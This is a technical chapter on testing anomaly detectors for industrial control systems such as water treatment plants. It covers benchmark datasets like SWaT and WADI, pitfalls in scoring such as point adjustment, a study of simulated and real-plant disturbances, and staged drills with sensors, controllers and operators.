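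SWaT is a water treatment plant run by iTrust, a Singapore research centre. It filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, which Goh, Adepu and colleagues describe in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems*. iTrust's staff launched 41 attacks in four days, according to the centre's page *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Koistinen and colleagues leave five of these out of their attack-by-attack analysis because they had no physical effect. *MTS-DVGAN* (2023) sorts the remaining 36 by target: 26 affect one device, four affect several devices in one stage, and six affect more than one stage. They include false sensor readings and reversed pump or valve states, and last from two minutes to about nine hours, according to *DAICS* (2020).

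SWaT's readings contain the noise and delays of real equipment. But its makers never repeated an attack. Testing a detector on the recording therefore shows how many different attacks it can find, but gives very little evidence of how reliably it finds any one kind.

The 2015 SWaT attacks remain the usual benchmark. Most later releases add data from normal operation, such as 136 hours in 2017 and a 100-hour run in 2023, but the July 2019 release has six attacks within one hour. iTrust's *Datasets* lists two newer releases, A11 from February 2026 and A12 from March 2026, but gives only their names and dates.

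WADI is a harder test than SWaT. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that three of WADI's 15 attacks change readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. A detector's low score on WADI may therefore be partly due to attacks that barely show in the data.

BATADAL's simulated attackers replay or shift readings to hide the effects of their attacks, so the dataset is useful for testing whether a detector can catch concealed attacks. However, it doesn't include faults such as dirty probes or worn valves, and because its readings are hourly, it can't be used to test whether a detector would respond within minutes.

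The HAI dataset covers several connected processes. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes a version with four separate training recordings and two test recordings, so a detector cannot rely on the test data continuing from where the training data stopped.

### Weaknesses of the recordings

With 36 attacks, each one changes the detection rate by almost three percentage points. InvarLLM detected 29 of the 36, or 81 percent, but with so few attacks the true rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. Even that range assumes the attacks are a random sample of what a plant might face, but researchers designed them for one particular plant.

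The labels can also be misleading. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) explains that SWaT's labels mark an attack from its launch, not from the moment the process starts to change. In the example tank, CUSUM needs 26 minutes to detect a false drift of 0.8 centimetres a minute. Scoring it against labels like SWaT's would count the first 25 minutes as missed, although CUSUM worked as intended.

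After an attack ends, the plant may need time to recover, and alarms during the recovery count as false positives. When Koistinen and colleagues stopped counting alarms directly next to attacks, their false positives fell by 40 percent. The survey suggests a third label, "System Unstable", for these periods.

Even the normal data needs checking. SWaT's first normal recording began while staff were emptying a tank, so for 30 minutes the level changed although no water appeared to flow in or out. iTrust later released a version without that half hour. According to its *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, iTrust also removed unstable periods from WADI and corrected the dates of attacks. Researchers now use more than one version of WADI, so scores reported on it may not be comparable. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) lists one version with 127 signals and 9.5 percent attack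 records, and another with 112 signals and 5.3 percent.

#### Shifts between training and test data

A larger problem is that normal operation in the test period can differ from normal operation in the training period. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured the residuals of five detectors on SWaT. For each detector, they set a limit that 1 percent of the normal training records exceeded. For four of the detectors, 78 to 80 percent of the normal test records exceeded the limit, compared with 1.3 percent for GeCo, which fits an equation to each signal.

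One remedy is to keep recalculating what counts as a normal residual. Shi and colleagues tried this with a moving 12-hour window. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. On WADI, updating raised the AUC of three detectors by 0.20 to 0.34. On SWaT, updating cut GeCo's AUC from 0.89 to 0.52, probably because part of a long attack fell inside the window and was treated as normal.

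Updating only when typical residuals had risen far above their expected size gave an average AUC of 0.81 across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. But Shi and colleagues examined each whole recording before deciding whether to update, which a live detector cannot do.

Newer SWaT releases don't solve the problem, because the plant's control logic also changed between releases. A detector may fail on them for that reason, even if the attacks are no harder to find.

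#### Repeated tuning on the same attacks

Using the recorded attacks to choose a threshold inflates published scores. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), for example, searches for the threshold that gives the highest F1 score. A detector should score lower at a plant that has no recorded attacks to use for this search.

Reusing a dataset causes a similar problem more slowly. After a decade of papers, researchers know which SWaT attacks detectors tend to miss, and can design new methods to catch them without adjusting a threshold on the test data.

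### Records, attacks and delay

Precision is the share of flagged records that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack records that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two, and all three are calculated from individual records. Two other measures are calculated per attack. Event-level recall is the share of attacks during which the detector raises at least one alarm, and detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm.

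Suppose a recording of the example tank has 1,000 one-minute records, including one attack of 100 minutes and two of 10 minutes. Two detectors give these results:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes flagged in the long attack | 80 | 5 |
| Minutes flagged in each short attack | 0 | 5 |
| Normal minutes flagged | 20 of 880 | 5 of 880 |
| Precision | 80% | 75% |
| Recall | 67% | 13% |
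| F1 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Event-level recall | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Detection delay | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |

Detector A has more than three times the F1 score of detector B, but most operators would prefer B because it finds every attack and raises fewer false alarms. If the gauge is stuck while the water rises 2 centimetres a minute, B also raises its alarm after the water has risen 8 centimetres, compared with 40 for A.

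The same thing happens on SWaT, where the longest attack accounts for roughly 60 percent of all attack records. Koistinen and colleagues' conformal threshold found more attacks than the threshold with the best F1, but its F1 was only 0.03, compared with 0.77, because it flags only sudden changes.

Event-level recall has the opposite weakness, since a detector that alarms constantly gets a perfect score. In the same study, the support vector machine that flagged most normal windows detected 33 attacks. Another model, which was given only summaries of network traffic, detected nine attacks with a low false-alarm rate. Its alarms kept pointing to the wrong controllers, so the researchers concluded that it had detected the attacks by chance.

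The average detection delay can also be misleading because it includes only the attacks that the detector found. A detector that misses the slowest and hardest attacks will have a shorter average.

### Point adjustment

Many papers change the detector's output before they calculate F1. Under a practice called point adjustment, one alarm anywhere in an attack makes every record of that attack count as detected. If an attack lasts 100 steps and the detector flags one of them, the adjustment raises recall for that attack from 1 percent to 100 percent.

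Precision rises as well. Suppose the detector also raised 20 false alarms, so only one of its 21 alarms was correct. Its precision is 5 percent and its F1 is 0.02. After adjustment, the one correct alarm counts as 100, while the false alarms still count as 20. Precision rises to 83 percent and F1 to 0.91.

*SC-GAT* (Ruckcharti and Arpanickkanondt, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.28 without point adjustment and 0.92 with it for a detector that combines SWaT's sensor readings with its network traffic. The paper attributes the low score to intermittent alarms and regards the high one as evidence that the detector recognises the start of critical attacks.

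#### Random alarms

A random detector can do even better. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, gave every record a random score, with these results:

| Dataset | F1 of random scores, with point adjustment | F1 of random scores, without it |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.109 |

Long attacks are easy to hit by accident. If a program flags 1 percent of SWaT's one-second records at random, it has a 99.8 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰) of hitting a ten-minute attack at least once. Point adjustment then counts nearly all the attack records, which make up 12 percent of the test data, as detected. False alarms make up less than 1 percent of the test data, so the program's F1 is about 0.96.

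Without adjustment, a detector that flags every SWaT record has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 12 percent, which gives an F1 of 0.216. SC-GAT's unadjusted F1 of 0.28 is only a little higher, and its adjusted F1 of 0.92 is lower than the random detector's. The 0.92 is therefore no evidence of skill, though the comparison doesn't show that SC-GAT flags records at random, since the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

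#### The case for point adjustment

*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues for point adjustment on practical grounds, saying that at a power plant it matters little how many times the score passes the threshold during an anomaly, as long as the detector finds it. The same should apply to water treatment and chemical plants, where one alarm can be enough to send a technician to a tank, even if the detector stays silent for the next 99 minutes. *DARTs* (2025) uses point adjustment for all its results, including those on SWaT and WADI.

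This is a good argument for counting attacks, but point adjustment counts one correct alarm once for every time point in the attack and each false alarm only once, so precision no longer measures the share of alarms that are real. It also hides how late an alarm came. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives short examples in which early and late alarms receive the same adjusted recall.

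*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu et al., 2018), which later papers credit with the practice, at least reported the average alert delay next to the score. Its detector monitored web services.

### Scores that replace point adjustment

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes several alternatives to point adjustment. One gives credit only if the first alarm comes within a set number of steps after the attack begins. Another, which Kim and colleagues proposed, requires the detector to flag at least K percent of an attack before the rest counts as detected. A composite F-score combines event-level recall with ordinary precision, which keeps the useful part of the operators' argument. The detector with one correct alarm and 20 false ones scores 0.09 on this measure, compared with 0.91 under point adjustment.

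A score can also subtract what guessing would achieve. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) borrows this correction from research on clustering:

corrected score = (score − expected random score) ÷ (perfect score − expected random score)

With Kim and colleagues' random results as the reference, SC-GAT's unadjusted 0.28 becomes 0.08. Its adjusted 0.92 falls below zero.

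Researchers can still inflate most scores by running a detector many times and reporting the best run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested 11 replacement scores with random detectors, mainly on 250 short recordings that each contain one anomaly. A single random run reached 90 percent of the best real detector's score on at most 11 percent of the recordings. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random runs, the share depended on the type of score:

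- It rose to 98 percent for the affiliation F1, which rewards alarms that are close to an anomaly in time.
- It rose to between 60 and 64 percent for scores that, like the AUC, compare detection with the false-alarm rate.
- It stayed at or below 14 percent for nearly all scores built on precision, and for the K percent rule.

Lyu recommends using precision-based scores and either reporting a single run or disclosing how many were tried. The tests did not include SWaT or WADI. Anomalies typically made up about 0.3 percent of each recording tested, while attacks make up 12 percent of SWaT, so precision-based scores may be somewhat easier to inflate on SWaT.

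### When the best detector changes

The best method can depend on the score used. Lenz and colleagues found this when they compared ways of sorting continuous readings into categories, a step that some detectors need. One method had a precision of 71 percent, meaning most of its alarms were correct, but its recall rounded to zero because it almost never raised an alarm.

The type of attack also affects a detector's score. Lenz, Weidmann and Henze (2026), in *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, ran two detectors that monitor network traffic and two that monitor the physical process on recordings from another water distribution testbed. The table gives the results for a form of recall designed for time series.

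| Attack type | Message timing | Kitsune (network traffic) | SVM (process) | GeCo (process) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.37 | **0.62** |
| Denial of service | **0.87** | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Forged reporting messages | **0.71** | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Manipulated operator view | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.53 | **0.71** |
| Loss of operator view | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.32 | **0.77** |

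GeCo did best overall, but it was weaker than the simple timing check against floods of network messages. The measure does not count false alarms, and many of the attacks fit several types, so the rows are not independent.

Lenz, Weidmann and Henze suggest that plants share reports of current attacks and choose detectors to match. Because switching completely would leave a plant exposed to other attacks, they also consider running several detectors and giving more weight to those suited to the current threat. Koistinen and colleagues' results support using more than one detector. On SWaT, their model found 20 attacks from sensor readings, 22 from detailed network data, and 26 when they combined the two, though combining them would also add together their false alarms.

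### What a fair results table contains

An operator comparing detectors needs to know how many attacks each one finds and how much work its false alarms cause. Koistinen and colleagues point out that papers often omit the number of attacks found. The following table uses invented results for one detector on SWaT.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | 2015 recording, without the tank-emptying period; 51 signals; 36 attacks |
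| Settings | Threshold chosen on the last normal day, before any test on attacks |
| Runs | Average and range of five runs, with none left out |
| False alarms | 0.2% of normal records; 4 alarms a day after merging consecutive ones |
| Attacks found | 22 of 36: 16 of 26 on one device, 6 of 10 on several |
| Delay | Median 3 minutes, longest 40; 14 attacks never found |
| Scores without adjustment | Precision 0.98, recall 0.60, F1 0.74 |
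| Baselines | The same figures for PCA, random alarms and constant alarms |

A list of each detector's results on each attack should accompany the table, because two detectors that both find 22 attacks may find different ones. Researchers who want to compare their work with older papers can add the point-adjusted F1, as long as they report the random detector's adjusted score next to it. Comparisons are also clearer when every detector runs at the same false-alarm rate. The table should also show how much harm attackers who adapt to the detector could do without causing an alarm.

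## Tests with constructed disturbances and live drills

A plant that has never recorded an attack can still test a detector on altered copies of its normal records. For the example tank, a tester might copy a day of readings, change the copied level readings from noon to one o'clock to 151 centimetres, and run both the original and the copy through the detector. The tester knows which readings are false and can repeat the test with a smaller change or another sensor. But an altered file can't show how equipment and staff would respond, so the plant also needs tests with real instruments and people.

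### Adding disturbances to normal records

Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, altered copies of data from a molten-sodium test facility at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. This gave them much more freedom than attacking the facility itself, and the original data showed normal operation at the same moment.

Testers build most disturbances from a few simple changes. They can add a constant offset, a growing drift or noise, and they can drop readings or replace them with older ones. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a test that altered industrial records with drift, dropouts, spikes and saturation, where a reading stops at a fixed upper or lower bound. Because the testers knew which sensors they had altered, they could also check whether the software identified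 those sensors as the source.

Deciding how large a disturbance should be is harder. Blakely, Li and colleagues scaled each attack to 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 percent of a chosen maximum. Attack size made a meaningful difference to detection in only six of the 12 scenarios they analysed, and in some cases detection got worse as the attack grew.

Altered records also leave out the controller's response to the false reading. If the tank's gauge really froze at 151 centimetres, the PLC would keep the inlet pump running past the point where it normally stops. In the altered copy, the pump still stops on time because the tester changed only the level readings.

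### A false-alarm rate fixed in advance

Before the test, the operator decides how many false alarms the control room can handle. The tester scores the unaltered readings, chooses a threshold that keeps false alarms within that limit, and counts how many altered readings score above the threshold. With a reading every 30 seconds, a detector makes 2,880 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about three false alarms a day, and 1 percent means about 29.

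Blakely, Li and colleagues instead reported the area under the curve (AUC). Their best detector averaged 0.785, where guessing would score 0.5. An operator can't tell from this number how many attacks the detector would catch at three false alarms a day, because the AUC also includes thresholds that would cause hundreds.

### The October 2026 Argonne study

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) fixed the false-alarm rate before seeing any results. The study compared 11 detectors on a real sodium facility, which has 143 measurement and command signals, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 such signals.

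The detectors belong to four families:

- Four classical methods include PCA and a change-point detector, which looks for sudden changes.
- Two neural networks are an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster.
- Two dependency methods learn which signals normally vary together.
- Three causal methods try to learn which signals influence which others.

Every detector used the same settings on both processes and trained only on unaltered data from the process it monitored.

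#### Four severity tiers

Blakely scaled the disturbances to each signal's own behaviour, so the same disturbance could run on two plants with no equipment in common. The software draws a value x from the signal's allowed range:

x = ℓ + S × b, where b follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β

Here ℓ is the bottom of the range, S is its width, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. Large values of α and β keep b close to the signal's usual average, while values below 1 push it towards the two ends.

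Suppose the example tank's level averages 210 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10, and its limits are 100 and 300. The parameters that Blakely gives for one simulated signal would then produce these levels:

| Tier | α and β | Levels drawn | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.63 and 43.73 | About two-thirds between 200 and 220 cm | The signal's usual values |
| 2 | 4.36 and 3.55 | About two-thirds between 177 and 243 cm, none outside 100 to 300 | The physics of the process and how signals affect each other |
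| 3 | 0.44 and 0.36 | Mostly towards 100 or 300 cm | The same, but the attacker accepts values at the limits |
| 4 | 0.42 and 0.38, over a wider range | Mostly towards 0 or 400 cm | Nothing |

The second tier matters most because its values are unusual but stay inside every limit. A simple limit alarm cannot catch them, so the plant depends on its detector. First-tier values look much like normal operation, so almost any detector will struggle with them. A limit alarm should catch many fourth-tier values. Blakely (2026) wrote in an earlier presentation, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, that a detector that catches only the fourth tier "provides no operational value".

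The new scale worked better than fixed percentages. On the real plant, the average AUC rose from the first tier to the fourth for nine of the 11 detectors and stayed flat for the other two.

#### Results at a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate

Blakely derived nine disturbances from an analysis of how the sodium facility's controls could fail. Two of them need equipment that the simulated plant doesn't have. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each family flagged at the second tier.

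| Disturbance | Classical: simulator → plant | Neural: simulator → plant |
|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | not possible → 1.00 | not possible → 0.12 |
| Readings that violate the physics | not possible → 1.00 | not possible → 0.10 |
| Artificial swings in flow | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 |
| Small setting changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 |
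| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 |
| Related signals shifted consistently | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 |
| Lost precision and added noise | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Drift with dropouts | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 |

On the simulator, the classical methods caught everything except the replay. On the real plant, they also missed the flow disturbance but kept a perfect score on the other five. The neural methods lost nearly all of their detection ability there, so an autoencoder chosen for its simulation results could perform very poorly in a real plant.

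The other two families also did worse on the real plant. The dependency methods flagged at least 84 percent of readings for five disturbances on the simulator, but on the plant they detected only the loss of precision. Blakely ranks the neural family lowest on the plant, which is correct for the average across the nine disturbances, although the dependency methods did worse than the neural ones on five of them. The causal family flagged at least 83 percent of readings for six disturbances on the simulator, but on the plant it flagged more than 20 percent for only two of those six.

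The classical scores somewhat overstate performance, because the table shows the best detector for each disturbance, chosen after the test, and there are more classical detectors to choose from. A plant would have to run several of them to get the same coverage, and their false alarms would add up. A low score is also not as bad as it looks, because the scores are based on individual readings rather than whole disturbances.

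#### Blind spots

The change-point detector shows why a plant needs detectors that measure different things. It scores each signal on how quickly it changes and how much it has recently varied. Adding 10 centimetres to every reading from the tank's gauge changes the difference between consecutive readings only when the offset begins. When related signals were shifted consistently, the detector's AUC on the real plant was 0.500, no better than guessing.

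The detector did even worse on sensors stuck at a false value, with an AUC of about 0.44. A stuck sensor has no noise, so the detector rated it as less suspicious than a healthy one. PCA, which compares the values themselves, detected the same disturbance perfectly.

#### Whether the ranking carries over

Detectors that did better on the simulator also tended to do better on the plant. Blakely measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. At a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate, tau was 0.54, and about 22 percent of detector pairs were in the opposite order on the plant.

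The evidence for this is weak. The 0.54 combines all four tiers. For the second tier alone, the average across five false-alarm rates was 0.23, which could easily be chance. The ranking also changed more between disturbances on the same plant than between the two plants. An engineer can use a simulator to draw up a shortlist if the simulated disturbances resemble those of concern at the plant, but should expect different detection rates in operation.

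#### The limit alarm

Blakely also tested a simple alarm that sounds when a sensor's reading leaves its allowed range. It raised no false alarms. It caught none of the readings that violate the physics at the first two tiers, 67 percent at the third and 83 percent at the fourth.

The limit alarm did much worse on the other disturbances. Across the eight that affect sensors with limits, its median detection rate was zero through the third tier and 11 percent at the fourth. Because a limit alarm misses most of the severe disturbances too, the argument for concentrating on the second tier is weaker. A plant should also test its detector at the third and fourth tiers.

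#### What the study leaves open

No attacker adapted to the detectors, so the published rates are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work against an attacker who knows the threshold. Urbina and colleagues' measure, the harm an attacker can do without triggering an alarm, would be more useful in that case.

The plant's operation was also unusually stable. Of the 2,796 segments in its record, 96.4 percent were steady operation, and none were start-ups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. Blakely expects that neural networks could do better than classical methods at a plant that often changes state.

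The detectors' training data included the unaltered version of the test period, and Blakely set the thresholds on the same data. The false-alarm rate could therefore be higher than 0.1 percent in a new month. The study's design also makes it impossible to separate the effect of simulation from the difference between a chemical process and a sodium loop. The results are, however, consistent with an earlier benchmark of 30 methods that Blakely cites, in which Hartung and colleagues found much lower scores on two pilot plants than are usually published for the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

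### From recorded data to the live plant

CISA and its partners advise operators to test an AI system first on crude test equipment that they can change quickly. More realistic hardware-in-the-loop tests follow, with real controllers connected to a simulated process. The system should move to the live plant only after enough of this testing. The following sequence applies this advice to the example tank. The pass criteria are illustrative, and a real plant would base its own on how quickly a false reading could cause harm.

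| Stage | Set-up | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | A month of normal readings that the detector has not seen, and altered copies of them | At most one false alarm in the month; a stuck gauge found within five minutes in at least 19 of 20 copies |
| Simulation | A simulated tank and controller that respond to the false level | The water never rises above 350 cm, even if the outlet pump stops |
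| Hardware in the loop | A real PLC that receives the gauge's current from a signal generator | The PLC recognises a fault current before the AI's next recommendation, and its cycle time stays normal |
| Spare instrument | A second gauge in the tank, connected to the monitoring software but not to any controller | The gauge passes every physical test three times, once at night |
| Supervised drill | The live plant and its usual crew | The crew knows the true level before half the time to overflow has passed |

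Testing on recorded data is the least expensive stage, so engineers can repeat it every time they retrain the detector. Even if a detector raises no false alarms in 30 days, it could still average one every ten days, at 95 percent confidence. If it finds 20 out of 20 disturbances, its true detection rate could be as low as 86 percent at the same confidence level.

A simulation adds the controller's response and can cover events the historian never recorded, such as a burst pipe or a start-up. But the Argonne results are a good reason not to trust simulated detection rates without checking them.

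Testing with hardware in the loop exposes faults in the connections. For example, a signal generator can send the PLC 10.04 milliamps, which represents a level of 151 centimetres, and then drop to 3.6 milliamps, which indicates a failed gauge. The tester checks whether the warning reaches the AI or is lost in a protocol converter. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter. They also recommend checking for delays and compatibility problems, and asking the vendor which software versions and protocols it tested.

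### Physical tests on a spare instrument

A technician can safely tamper with a sensor if no controller or safety shutdown uses it. The following tests suit a waterworks with a spare level gauge and a few cameras.

| Test | Procedure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a camera | Put a cap on the lens for two minutes while someone watches the area in person | An alarm within 30 seconds that names the camera |
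| Turn a camera | Swing it by 30 degrees, then return it to a marked position | The same |
| Disconnect the spare gauge | Unplug its cable | The software marks the level as bad within a minute, and the AI receives neither a zero nor the old value as a current reading |
| Apply a known offset | Add 10 cm in the gauge's settings | An alarm at the next reading |
| Apply a slow drift | Add 0.8 cm every minute | An alarm within 30 minutes |
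| Open the gauge's housing | Do this without a work order in the system | An alarm, followed by a call from the operator |

The camera tests are especially valuable because public datasets only simulate tampering.

The offset test can expose two conflicting settings. With the cumulative sum test from the earlier example, a sudden 10-centimetre offset exceeds the alarm threshold at once. But the next prediction starts from the shifted reading, so the residual returns to normal a minute later. If the plant also requires three failures in a row before it alerts anyone, the operator will never hear about the offset.

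Testing a change that the detector is expected to miss is also useful. A 5-centimetre offset adds only 4.4 centimetres to the running total, below the threshold of 5, so it normally causes no alarm. If the test confirms this, the operator knows how large an error can pass unnoticed.

After the test, a second person should check that the technician has restored everything, because a test that leaves a sensor disconnected or an alarm muted can do more harm than the fault it was meant to find. At Buncefield, for example, the high-level switch was missing its padlock. The technician should also label the false readings in the historian so that nobody trains a detector on them as normal data.

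### Live attacks on Singapore's test plants

Unlike prepared disturbances, human attackers can look for gaps in a detector. iTrust, the centre that runs SWaT, organises the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown, in which invited teams attack its test plants over the internet. iTrust (2026) reports that 53 teams from 16 countries competed in a 48-hour qualifying round in 2025. The ten best teams each had four hours of access to linked plants for water treatment, water distribution and electric power.

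iTrust's *Finals Briefing* (2025) sets out rules that a utility could adapt for its own drills. The teams first had a three-hour session to study the plants, during which they could not attack. In the finals, a team had to state its goal, explain how it would launch the attack and wait for a judge's permission. This lets the plant's staff prepare to intervene and gives an exact start time for measuring detection delay. iTrust also recorded every session.

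Teams earned extra points for attacks that were hard to detect. According to the briefing, these points depended on alerts from a network intrusion detector and the number of data packets sent, so an attack could score well and still be obvious from the water levels. A plant that wants to test its sensor checks should also count the alarms those checks raise.

The exercise described in iTrust's *CISS 2025* (2025) was meant partly to validate detection technology, but the results given there rank only the attackers. In the 2022 exercise, a detector that combined invariants with learned models found 19 of the 22 attacks that iTrust's own team launched on SWaT. The three it missed did not push the process outside its normal design, and its three false alarms came while the plant was recovering from an attack. The detector came from the same centre as the attackers, so an independent team might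 have found more gaps.

The 2022 drill also had safety limits. Operators watched the plant during each attack and ended the attack after a set time. They stopped an attempt to overflow a tank when the water reached 1,250 millimetres, and left ten minutes between attacks for the plant to recover.

Detectors need a clean baseline before a drill. Before its 2024 exercise, iTrust (2024) ran the plants normally, told the detector teams what the operators were doing and banned active network scanning. A separate challenge on SWaT that year followed much the same sequence as the one for the example tank. iTrust (2024) first gave entrants 36 hours of normal data and 36 hours of data with undisclosed anomalies, some of them physical. The live phase included a six-hour session for setting baselines and a six-hour evaluation the next day.

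False sensor data is also a problem outside waterworks. The 2026 exercise turned to power and shipping, and iTrust's *CISS 2026* (2026) describes a scenario that required attackers to manipulate a ship's systems to conceal its location.

### Testing people and the fallback

A detector that passes every technical test can still fail to protect the tank if the operator ignores its alarm or nobody knows how to run the pump by hand. A drill is also the obvious way to test the plant's instructions for bypassing the AI.

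| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Show a doubtful level from the spare gauge, without warning the operator | Someone reads the scale on the tank within 30 minutes, and nobody resets the gauge first |
| Switch off the AI for a shift | The level stays between 100 and 300 cm, and no other alarm goes unanswered |
| Run the inlet pump by hand for an hour | The operator keeps the level in the same range without outside help |
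| Stop the regular messages from the monitoring device | The control room gets an alarm within three minutes |
| Mark ten sensors as doubtful at once | The crew visits the tank closest to overflowing first |
| Load the backup program onto a spare PLC | The program matches the trusted copy and runs correctly |

The shift supervisor has to know about the test even when it is unannounced. The supervisor should choose a quiet period with the tank about half full, post someone at the scale with a radio, and set a level at which the drill ends. The drill also ends if a real alarm sounds. The controller should keep using a good gauge, and the safety shutdown should stay on throughout.

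A crew that passes a test on a weekday morning may fail it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when one operator is on duty and the nearest technician is an hour away. The plant should therefore repeat the tests on different shifts and include new staff and contractors.

Larger exercises test whether organisations can work together. Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF, 2025) reports that more than 250 people took part in a national exercise in November 2025, with all 11 of the country's critical sectors represented. They defended their systems against live simulated attacks by a team of government planners.

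A small utility can't stage anything like that, but its staff can practise on a digital twin. iTrust and The Water Tower, its partner in Georgia, ran such a session in October 2025 for people from US water utilities. Trainers launched attacks on a simulated SWaT, and the participants had to detect them, respond and restore the plant. One participant said this kind of practice "is difficult to do in a live environment".
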